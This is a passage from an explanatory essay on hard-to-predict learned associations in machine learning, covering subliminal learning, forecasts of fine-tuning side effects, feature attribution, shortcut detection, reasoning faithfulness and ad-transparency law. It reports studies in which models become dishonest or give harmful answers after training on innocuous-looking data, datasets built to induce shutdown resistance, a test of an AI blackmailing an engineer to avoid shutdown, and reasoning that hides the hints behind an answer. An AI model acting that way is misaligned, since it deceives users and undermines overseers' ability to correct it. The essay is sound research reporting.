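Later work suggests that LoRA is only one way to produce the effect. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that low ranks need larger learning rates, whereas the June study used the same rate throughout. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect no longer rose and fell. It was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily. With 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% after full fine-tuning.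 (They chose the rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so a developer who tuned for something else might see less.)

The researchers attribute the effect to regularization, meaning any constraint on how freely training can fit the data. At rank 256 with 10,000 lists, the student barely acquired the preference, but a penalty on large weights made it about as strong as at rank 8. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference with far more data. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that restricting which layers were adapted had the same effect as other constraints. Its rank-128 adapters transmitted a preference for cats when limited to the first 14 layers, but not when they covered every layer. Perhaps a constrained student cannot learn many separate details of the lists, so it learns one broad change that fits them all and also affects its answers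 about animals.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the effect outside LoRA. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs will not move against the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. For squared error, let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters and J(x) the matrix of derivatives of the outputs for input x with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately J(x)Δ, and the student's step is proportional to J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The inner product of that step with Δ is proportional to ‖J(x)Δ‖², which cannot be negative.

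The theorem does not show that a preference will be large enough to notice after thousands of steps, or that it will transfer from a teacher that was only given a prompt. Whether researchers see an effect can depend on the training settings. Nief and colleagues found almost none in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe searched for suitable settings and reached nearly 100% for some animals in the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found almost no effect in Ministral, a French model, but they tested it only at rank 8, so it may not be immune.

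The effect was more reliable in OpenAI's commercial models than in open ones, and it extended beyond animals. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A student model trained on number lists from this fine-tuned model gave such answers almost 10% of the time, versus 0% for the original GPT-4.1, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not determine whether their findings about LoRA apply to it. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that the service no longer offers the GPT-4.1 models, so outsiders cannot repeat those experiments.

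## How far unexpected associations can be predicted

The teacher model that favoured wolves produced 10,000 lists containing only numbers, and someone who read them all would have found no sign that a model trained on them would favour wolves too. In the other cases there were more warning signs, but rarely enough for anyone to predict the link.

| Link | Where it came from | Did it hold outside the training data? | Could anyone have named it beforehand? | How people found it |
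|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curly fries and intelligence | A pattern among Facebook users, cause unknown | The model as a whole did; unknown for this page | No | Researchers listed the strongest predictors |
| Photographs and the gender of an ad's audience | Probably responses to earlier ads | Yes, even for photographs people could not see | Roughly, from stereotypes | Ads that differed only in the picture |
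| Grindr and a sex-offender app | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely | A user noticed it |
| Knee X-rays and beer | Probably clues to the clinic, the machine or the patient's sex | Unknown at other clinics | Researchers chose the link, but not the clues behind it | They trained a network to look for it |
| Liking yellow and driving a school bus | Words that occur together in text | Yes, in newly written prompts | Often, by someone who had seen the prompt | Pairs of prompts with and without the detail |
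| Playfulness and goblins | A reward signal, then training on the model's own outputs | Yes, under other prompts and in a later model | Perhaps a verbal tic, but not this word | Complaints, word counts and reward scores |
| Lists of numbers and wolves | Side effects of the teacher's prompt | Mostly under the training prompt | Only by someone who knew the teacher's prompt | Researchers asked the student about animals |

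*The seven cases compared.*

Some of these links reflect facts about the world. Fans of the curly fries page probably did score higher than other users, and American school buses are yellow. The link between knees and beer probably comes largely from how researchers gathered the data. The links involving goblins and wolves came from the training procedure.

The origin of each association affects what a forecaster could have checked. Before training a network, researchers could have compared beer drinking across sites, machines and sexes, and concluded that an X-ray would carry some information about it. To predict the goblins, OpenAI would have had to examine which outputs its reward signal favoured. The wolf signal depends on the model that wrote the numbers, so studying wolves or numbers would not have helped to predict it.

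Any large dataset contains chance correlations and traces of how people collected it, so it is easy to predict that a model will form some unwanted link. Predicting which link it will form, or how far that link will spread, is harder. OpenAI might have expected a reward for playfulness to produce some verbal tic, but it would have needed much more information to predict that the tic would involve goblins or would appear in answers written without the Nerdy prompt.

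### Equal test scores, different shortcuts

One obstacle to predicting which link a model will learn is underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves the test score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks can reflect information that is not in the photograph, so a model needs to use them to get the best possible score, and every well-trained model should have the fault of relying on them. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the fault could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

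To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

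A similar experiment showed that seeds can affect which social stereotypes a model relies on. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences contained enough information to identify the person without assumptions about gender. All the versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate versions did not rely noticeably more on gender, so a good score did not require this shortcut.

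A company could retrain a model on the same data and get the same test score without realising that the new model relies on a different shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that check specific behaviour, such as accuracy with a new type of camera, but these tests help only with problems that someone has anticipated.

The chest X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues later found a similar gap between test scores and performance on new images. Random variation also affects the fine-tuning of language models, where some unexpected effects disappear when researchers repeat the training on the same data. In the wolf experiments, however, the choice of dataset mattered much more than random variation.

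### What people expect from a few good answers

People who use a model rarely run stress tests. They try a few questions and infer from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the "human generalization function".

Two imaginary models that never make a mistake in arithmetic illustrate the danger of overestimating what a model can do. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn earlier. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. If she correctly sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, she gives it 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. If she assumes that the second can do all mathematics, she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and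 100 wrong ones. The more capable model is the worse choice for her if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To measure people's expectations, researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions did not change people's minds, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. A BERT model trained on the responses could predict when beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, so people's expectations follow regular patterns. These patterns can mislead people, as when seeing a correct economics calculation made them more confident about a basic arithmetic question that Llama 2 70B got wrong.

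Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models using the BERT model's estimates of b, a person's confidence that an answer will be right. A right answer scores b and a wrong answer scores α(1 − b), where α is the weight given to mistakes. This corresponds to relying on a model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at 99%, with 0.392.

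The difference at the 99% threshold is small. Nearly all the weight at that threshold is on questions that a model got wrong, and judging from the scores, people's average confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for all eight models. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but people were no better at anticipating them. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The study did not test whether people's expectations improve with longer use.

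### Reading the training data for warnings

Developers have an advantage over users because they can inspect the data before training. Even so, Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026).

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether an AI system could predict the faults that fine-tuning would cause. They compiled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice tests. Seventeen leading language models, asked the questions directly, had AUCs from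 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

A system that broke the problem into parts reached 0.80. One language model searched the dataset for harmful patterns and wrote a report. Another read the report and scored how strongly the data would push a model towards each of 16 faults. The system then fed four numbers into a logistic regression:

- the score for the fault in question
- the highest score for any fault
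- how often the fault had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how often the target model already showed it

The researchers trained the regression on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones and on new datasets. Of the two scores based on the data, it relied almost entirely on the highest score for any fault. That score is the same whichever fault the question concerns, which suggests that the system was better at recognising a harmful dataset than at predicting which harm it would cause.

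Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. The average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes was 0.206, where lower is better, while the regression scored 0.134. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17.

Most of the datasets in this benchmark contained examples written to teach a fault, so the system could look for signs of the fault in the data. Ye and colleagues studied the harder case of data that looks ordinary. They used several automated methods to search for small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that would produce a chosen behaviour without containing obvious signs of it. In one method, a program generated datasets from written descriptions, fine-tuned a small model on each, and repeatedly revised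 the most successful descriptions. The searches produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The analysis covered 168 predictions by 21 people.

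| How the study counted a correct answer | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was designed to produce | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

*Accuracy in predicting the effects of training data, from Ye and colleagues.*

The 86% figure overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's predictive ability because, when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 67% of the datasets produced. Giving that answer every time would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched the intended behaviour far more often than people's did.

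GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in the study by Chen and colleagues, probably because it had to judge whether an effect would occur at all. Here it knew that each dataset had an effect and could choose from a list of eight, advantages that a developer with a new dataset would not have. But Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with hidden effects, so their results do not show how often ordinary data would surprise an expert.

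Reading the training data helps little when the signal is as well hidden as the preference for wolves. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that averages the internal activations the training data produces in the original model, then adds this average to the model's activations while it answers questions. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the method predicted that fine-tuning would make it name pandas in 23.2% of answers. The actual figure was 63.4%, so the method detected the change but greatly underestimated its size. Searches of the data for keywords or related meanings predicted 0%. The method also took less processor time than fine-tuning. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the panda prediction took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning.

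### How far a trained trait spreads

A developer who knows which trait the data will teach still needs to work out what else will change. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to estimate this. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show a trait and when they show the opposite. If two traits have similar vectors, training a model on one might also change the other.

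Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this idea on values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. They trained four models on each of 49 values separately and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. They expressed an increase as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5.

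The similarity between two values' written descriptions was almost useless for predicting how training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations, which include persona vectors, reached 0.45. The researchers estimated that the highest correlation any similarity measure could reach was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse.

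Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared a wider range of forecasts. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, chosen from 24 traits such as cooperation, spitefulness and claiming to be sentient, and measured the effect on the other traits. Across all the methods they tried for bringing out a trait, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the intended one.

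| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

*How well different forecasts predicted the effects of fine-tuning on other traits, from Hunter and colleagues.*

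Some of the effects differed from what we would expect from human psychology. Training a model to be cooperative made it more likely to comply with harmful requests and to punish. Training it to claim sentience made it more likely to protect itself. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some individual effects may be due to chance.

These figures suggest that the best way to predict an association is to try the same training on another model, though this seems to work least well for the strangest links. The cat numbers from one Qwen model had almost no effect on Qwen models of other sizes, so a trial on a smaller model would have missed the effect. Ye and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. All five models showed the intended behaviour for 72% of the datasets overall, 84% of those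 whose effect AI auditors had predicted, and 53% of those whose effect every auditor had missed.

Chen and colleagues' regression also gave better results than forecasts based on how weaker models had responded to the same data. However, their questions had yes-or-no answers, so similar changes in two models could lead to opposite answers.

### Alignment training that carried over

Developers want some traits to spread beyond the training examples, because alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, can cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of stopping Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI system could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

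Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it down to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

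The researchers got the same improvement on the test from just 3 million tokens of very different training data. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never had to act in a dilemma of its own. The model trained on these conversations also did best overall in an audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

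Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as correct actions. They reached this explanation after comparing many datasets, and several results surprised them. For instance, adding descriptions of software tools to harmlessness training substantially reduced misbehaviour, although the tools did not help with the users' requests. Even with full access to the data and the model, they learned how far the training would carry over mainly by trying it.

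In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, and one of its aims is now to predict how training will affect their alignment. The experiments with ethical advice used older models, so they do not show whether training on the same data would generalize as widely in the models Anthropic is training now.

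## What an explanation of an unexpected association can show

People still can't reliably predict unexpected links, so they mostly have to explain them after they appear. An explanation can answer three questions: which inputs moved a particular output, what in training created the link, and why the link holds in the world, if it does. Answering one does not answer the others. Anyone with Kosinski and colleagues' fitted model could calculate how much liking the Curly Fries page raised a user's predicted intelligence, but nobody knows why the page's fans scored higher. OpenAI's audit traced the goblins to a reward signal, but that link reflected no fact about the world.

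### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a model unexplainable. A model is "inscrutable" if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot work out what it would do with a given input. It is "nonintuitive" if a person can follow the rule but cannot think of a sensible reason for it. The paper illustrates a nonintuitive rule with a hypothetical example from the law professor Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast.

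A simpler model can fix inscrutability but not nonintuitiveness. Requiring causal links wouldn't fix nonintuitiveness either, because causes can be just as strange. Mood, sleep and food all affect what people do, often in ways people wouldn't expect.

Selbst and Barocas argue that laws and technical tools deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Once a tool has revealed a model's rule, people use intuition to decide whether the rule is acceptable. This works for rules that are obviously good or bad, but intuition helps little with a pattern that is real and merely odd.

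### Dividing the credit for a prediction

*Feature attribution* methods are used to identify which inputs mattered by dividing the credit for one output among the input features. One of the most widely used, SHAP, relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

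Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of pneumonia on average. For one patient, it predicts 30% given only the shadow on the lung in the X-ray, 20% given only a certain hospital's metal token in the X-ray, and 60% given both.

| Order | Credit to the shadow | Credit to the token |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Token first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

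*Shapley values for two features, in percentage points.*

In symbols, let v be the average prediction when the model knows only the features in brackets. The credit for feature A, when B is the only other feature, is:

½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

To calculate v, the method keeps the patient's values for the known features and draws the others from a set of comparison examples called the baseline, often the training data. A different baseline can give different credits. Ten features have over 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually approximate the average.

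The two credits add up to 50 percentage points, the difference between this patient's 60% and the average of 10%. This property is called completeness. SHAP also has linearity, which means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, another common method, has both properties.

A credit of 20 points would show a doctor that the model was using the token, but not how much the prediction would change without it. Hiding the token would lower the prediction from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 points.

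### The same credit for opposite behaviour

The mismatch can be much worse than 20 against 30. Suppose a model decides loans using only the number of credit cards an applicant has. The average chance of approval is 50%, and an applicant with four cards has an 80% chance, so completeness requires a credit of +30 for the cards. That credit would be the same whether a fifth card raised the chance to 85%, lowered it to 70% or left it unchanged.

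Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They showed that for any credit a feature might receive, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Someone who sees only the credit therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when judging whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether small changes to the feature would affect the output at all.

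The proof covers every method that is complete and linear. It assumes that the baseline includes examples outside the range of changes being considered, and that the models can represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can. It concerns only the worst case, so attributions might still be informative about the models people usually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against relying on this. The first is a proof about a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. Under certain conditions, the sign of the credit is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

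They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as its gradient, could do better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, although the test treated each pixel as a feature, and few people would ask about a single pixel.

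These errors matter because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss researchers who analyzed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the relevant feature changed. For the X-ray, that would mean covering the token and comparing the predictions.

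*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributing predictions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to whole groups instead.

### Shortcuts that the user did not suspect

Only someone who already suspects the token would think to cover it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag "MGH" to images of children who had not reached puberty.

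To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images from other categories and counted how often the prediction switched to the category it marked. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and required the comparison networks to switch less than 10% of the time.

The researchers tried feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew the shortcut and it was visible, attribution and concept activation could confirm it. Both did worse with the blur. Attribution also highlighted shortcuts in networks that did not use them.

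When the researchers examined only images without the shortcut, as an unsuspecting user might, none of the methods reliably separated the faulty networks from the sound ones. This is understandable for attribution, which cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. Concept activation is limited instead by requiring the user to name the concept first.

In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants detect the problem. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

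*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some of these methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It measures how far explanations from a model with a shortcut differ from those of a model without it. A difference shows that the explanations contain useful information, but a developer with one suspect model may have no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

### Programs that search for shortcuts

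Two tools from 2026 aim to find associations that no person has suspected by having language models propose what to look for. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests its tool mainly on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86 in this data. That makes the word a possible shortcut, but does not show that a model trained on the data uses it.

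UNMASK separates the two questions:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small yes-or-no test that a computer can run.
2. The program keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
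4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning that determines the right label, and a second one checks the rewriting.
5. The program measures how much the classifier's probability for the label falls.

Ten patterns from MNLI passed the statistical tests, including word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. The last two steps confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for its successor RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by 10, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to use it.

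In online comments labelled toxic or harmless, six of the ten patterns involved words for demographic groups, and both models relied on all ten patterns when the program tested them together. A search for the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's final layer. Accuracy in the group where BERT did worst rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

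On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, even though they were strongly linked to the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the classifier should use words that express sentiment. The result does not show that the model ignores such words, since a rewritten review that is still positive probably contains other positive words.

UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as an exact test, which excludes features such as tone. The rewriting can also change more than the pattern. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the right label. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on data for testing reward models and found links between preferred answers and features such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals. OpenAI had to choose the word "goblin" before it could compare reward scores, whereas a search like this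 could suggest the word. But this test involved no reward model, so it shows only what such a model could learn from the data.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, applied a similar idea to sound. They trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with a particular background sound. Their method silences short segments of a recording to find which ones most affect the prediction. Six audio models describe what remains, and a language model lists the recurring sounds. The method keeps any sound that at least three of the six support.

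| Target | Background in training | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without it | Background the method named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None |

*Results from Bolaños and colleagues. Accuracy is the average of the rates for the target and for all other sounds.*

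Four classifiers did significantly worse without the background, so they had learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it gave only "Continuous Sound", which someone would have to check by listening. It did not flag the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use, but one such case is little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms.

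The lists also contained some strange entries. The audio models described applause as an "Explosion" and a small dog as "Sneezing", and "Beep" probably came from music that broke off abruptly. Someone who did not know which shortcuts the researchers had planted would have to investigate these entries too.

### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning seems to be an easier source of explanations. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains how researchers test such reasoning. They add a cue to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning describes the cue's influence.

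In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints that change their answers, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its overall rate would be about 48% with equal numbers of each, but about 25% if only a quarter of the hints were harmful. A single percentage for a model therefore means little without a description of the hints. One possible reason for the gap is that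 harmful hints conflict with the model's own working and so need discussion.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes tests in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have depended on the part they changed.

Even an accurate account of this kind covers only how the model reached one answer. The student model that named wolves had no record of the teacher's prompt, so its reasoning could not have revealed where the preference came from.

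### What ad platforms tell users

Most people encounter explanations of automated choices in notices such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?". Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked these notices in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* by buying ads aimed at volunteers who had installed a program that recorded what they saw. The researchers could compare each notice with the targeting they had chosen.

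In 79 experiments the ads required two or three attributes at once, and every notice showed just one. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, the notice always showed the more common one. An ad for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice that mentioned only video games. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everybody meets. In 65 experiments where no location was chosen, the notices still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people near the user's current location.

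Facebook's lists of users' interests gave a reason for each entry, but about 97% of the reasons were vague. For example, Facebook stated that the user had liked a page related to the interest, without naming the page.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determine who sees an ad. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) studied 48,511 notices shown to users in Germany. They classed an explanation as precise if it gave actual values, such as an age range. About 99% of explanations were precise on Facebook and Instagram, compared with 77% on X and about 1% on YouTube.

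A precise notice about why an ad appeared can still leave out the reason that mattered. To test YouTube's notices, the researchers entered 60 searches from four new profiles with different privacy settings. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. For those ads, search terms were listed as a reason only in the notices for the profile with personalisation and search history switched on. The other profiles' notices gave only the time of day and general location.

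The Act also requires very large platforms to keep public records of their ads. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign in which they chose only a country and let Google's software find the audience. Google's public record also listed demographic information and contextual signals, and attributed both to the advertiser. Someone auditing that record would wrongly blame the advertiser for any skew.

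Notices about targeting also leave out much of how ads are delivered. Ali and colleagues' experiment with transparent photographs used the same targeting for every ad, so an accurate list of the advertiser's targeting choices could not have explained why men saw some ads more often.

### Duties to explain in European law

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that companies make about them entirely by computer. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

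The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values cannot reliably show this, but a company could find out by running the model again with the data changed.

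Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers recommendations, but in more general terms. Online platforms, except small ones, must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This includes the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. An app store could comply by disclosing that it recommends apps people often install together, without explaining why it listed a sex-offender app beside Grindr.

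Neither rule requires a company to show why a correlation holds in the world. A lender that gave people lower scores because of the fruit they eat could meet the duty described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by clearly explaining how it did so, though other laws might forbid the practice.

### Whether a link must make sense before anyone uses it

The writer David Weinberger thinks people can use a link without knowing its cause. In KMWorld's *Signs, causes and machine learning*, he compares machine learning to older cultures that looked for signs in nature instead of causes. Likes for Nicki Minaj correlated with extroversion and Likes for Hello Kitty with openness, and thousands of such signs together can support a useful prediction. He accepts that a valid correlation presumably has an explanation, but says the causes may be too many and too subtle to find. He thinks people don't need to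 find them if the predictions are accurate enough, meaning that those given a 72% chance come true about 72% of the time.

This standard is clear, and developers can test whether a model meets it. But a model that meets it in one place may fail in another. The imaginary model that predicted beer drinking from the X-ray machine, for example, failed at a third clinic. Developers will find it hard to predict where a link will fail unless they have some idea of why it holds.

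Cory Doctorow (2020), in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, objects that the data itself may misrepresent the world. Police may record more crime in Black neighbourhoods because they stop and search more people there, and because some innocent people plead guilty instead of fighting the charges. A model trained on these records could predict new records well while being wrong about where crime occurs. Weinberger's test would not detect the error, because the outcomes used to check the predictions have the same bias. Doctorow argues that someone has to learn how the data was produced, including by talking to the people it describes.

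His other main example is weaker. He describes how physicists predicted at most 100 coronavirus infections at an American college, which had over 700 cases within days because their model left out students' parties. Models of epidemics normally include a theory of how infection spreads. If this one did, it failed because its theory was incomplete, not because it lacked one.

Requiring every link to make sense in advance could also rule out real ones. Eye specialists knew of no reason why a photograph of the retina should reveal a person's sex, yet later measurements showed real differences between the sexes. The requirement would still let bad links through, because people can usually invent a plausible explanation for them.

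When people cannot tell by intuition whether a model's rules are sound, Selbst and Barocas propose judging how developers built it. Developers would document their choices, the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under, so that others could judge whether they took enough care. Such records can show where to test a link, but they cannot prove that it is sound. For the knee X-rays, a record of which clinic and machine produced each image would be more useful than any theory of how knees relate to beer drinking.
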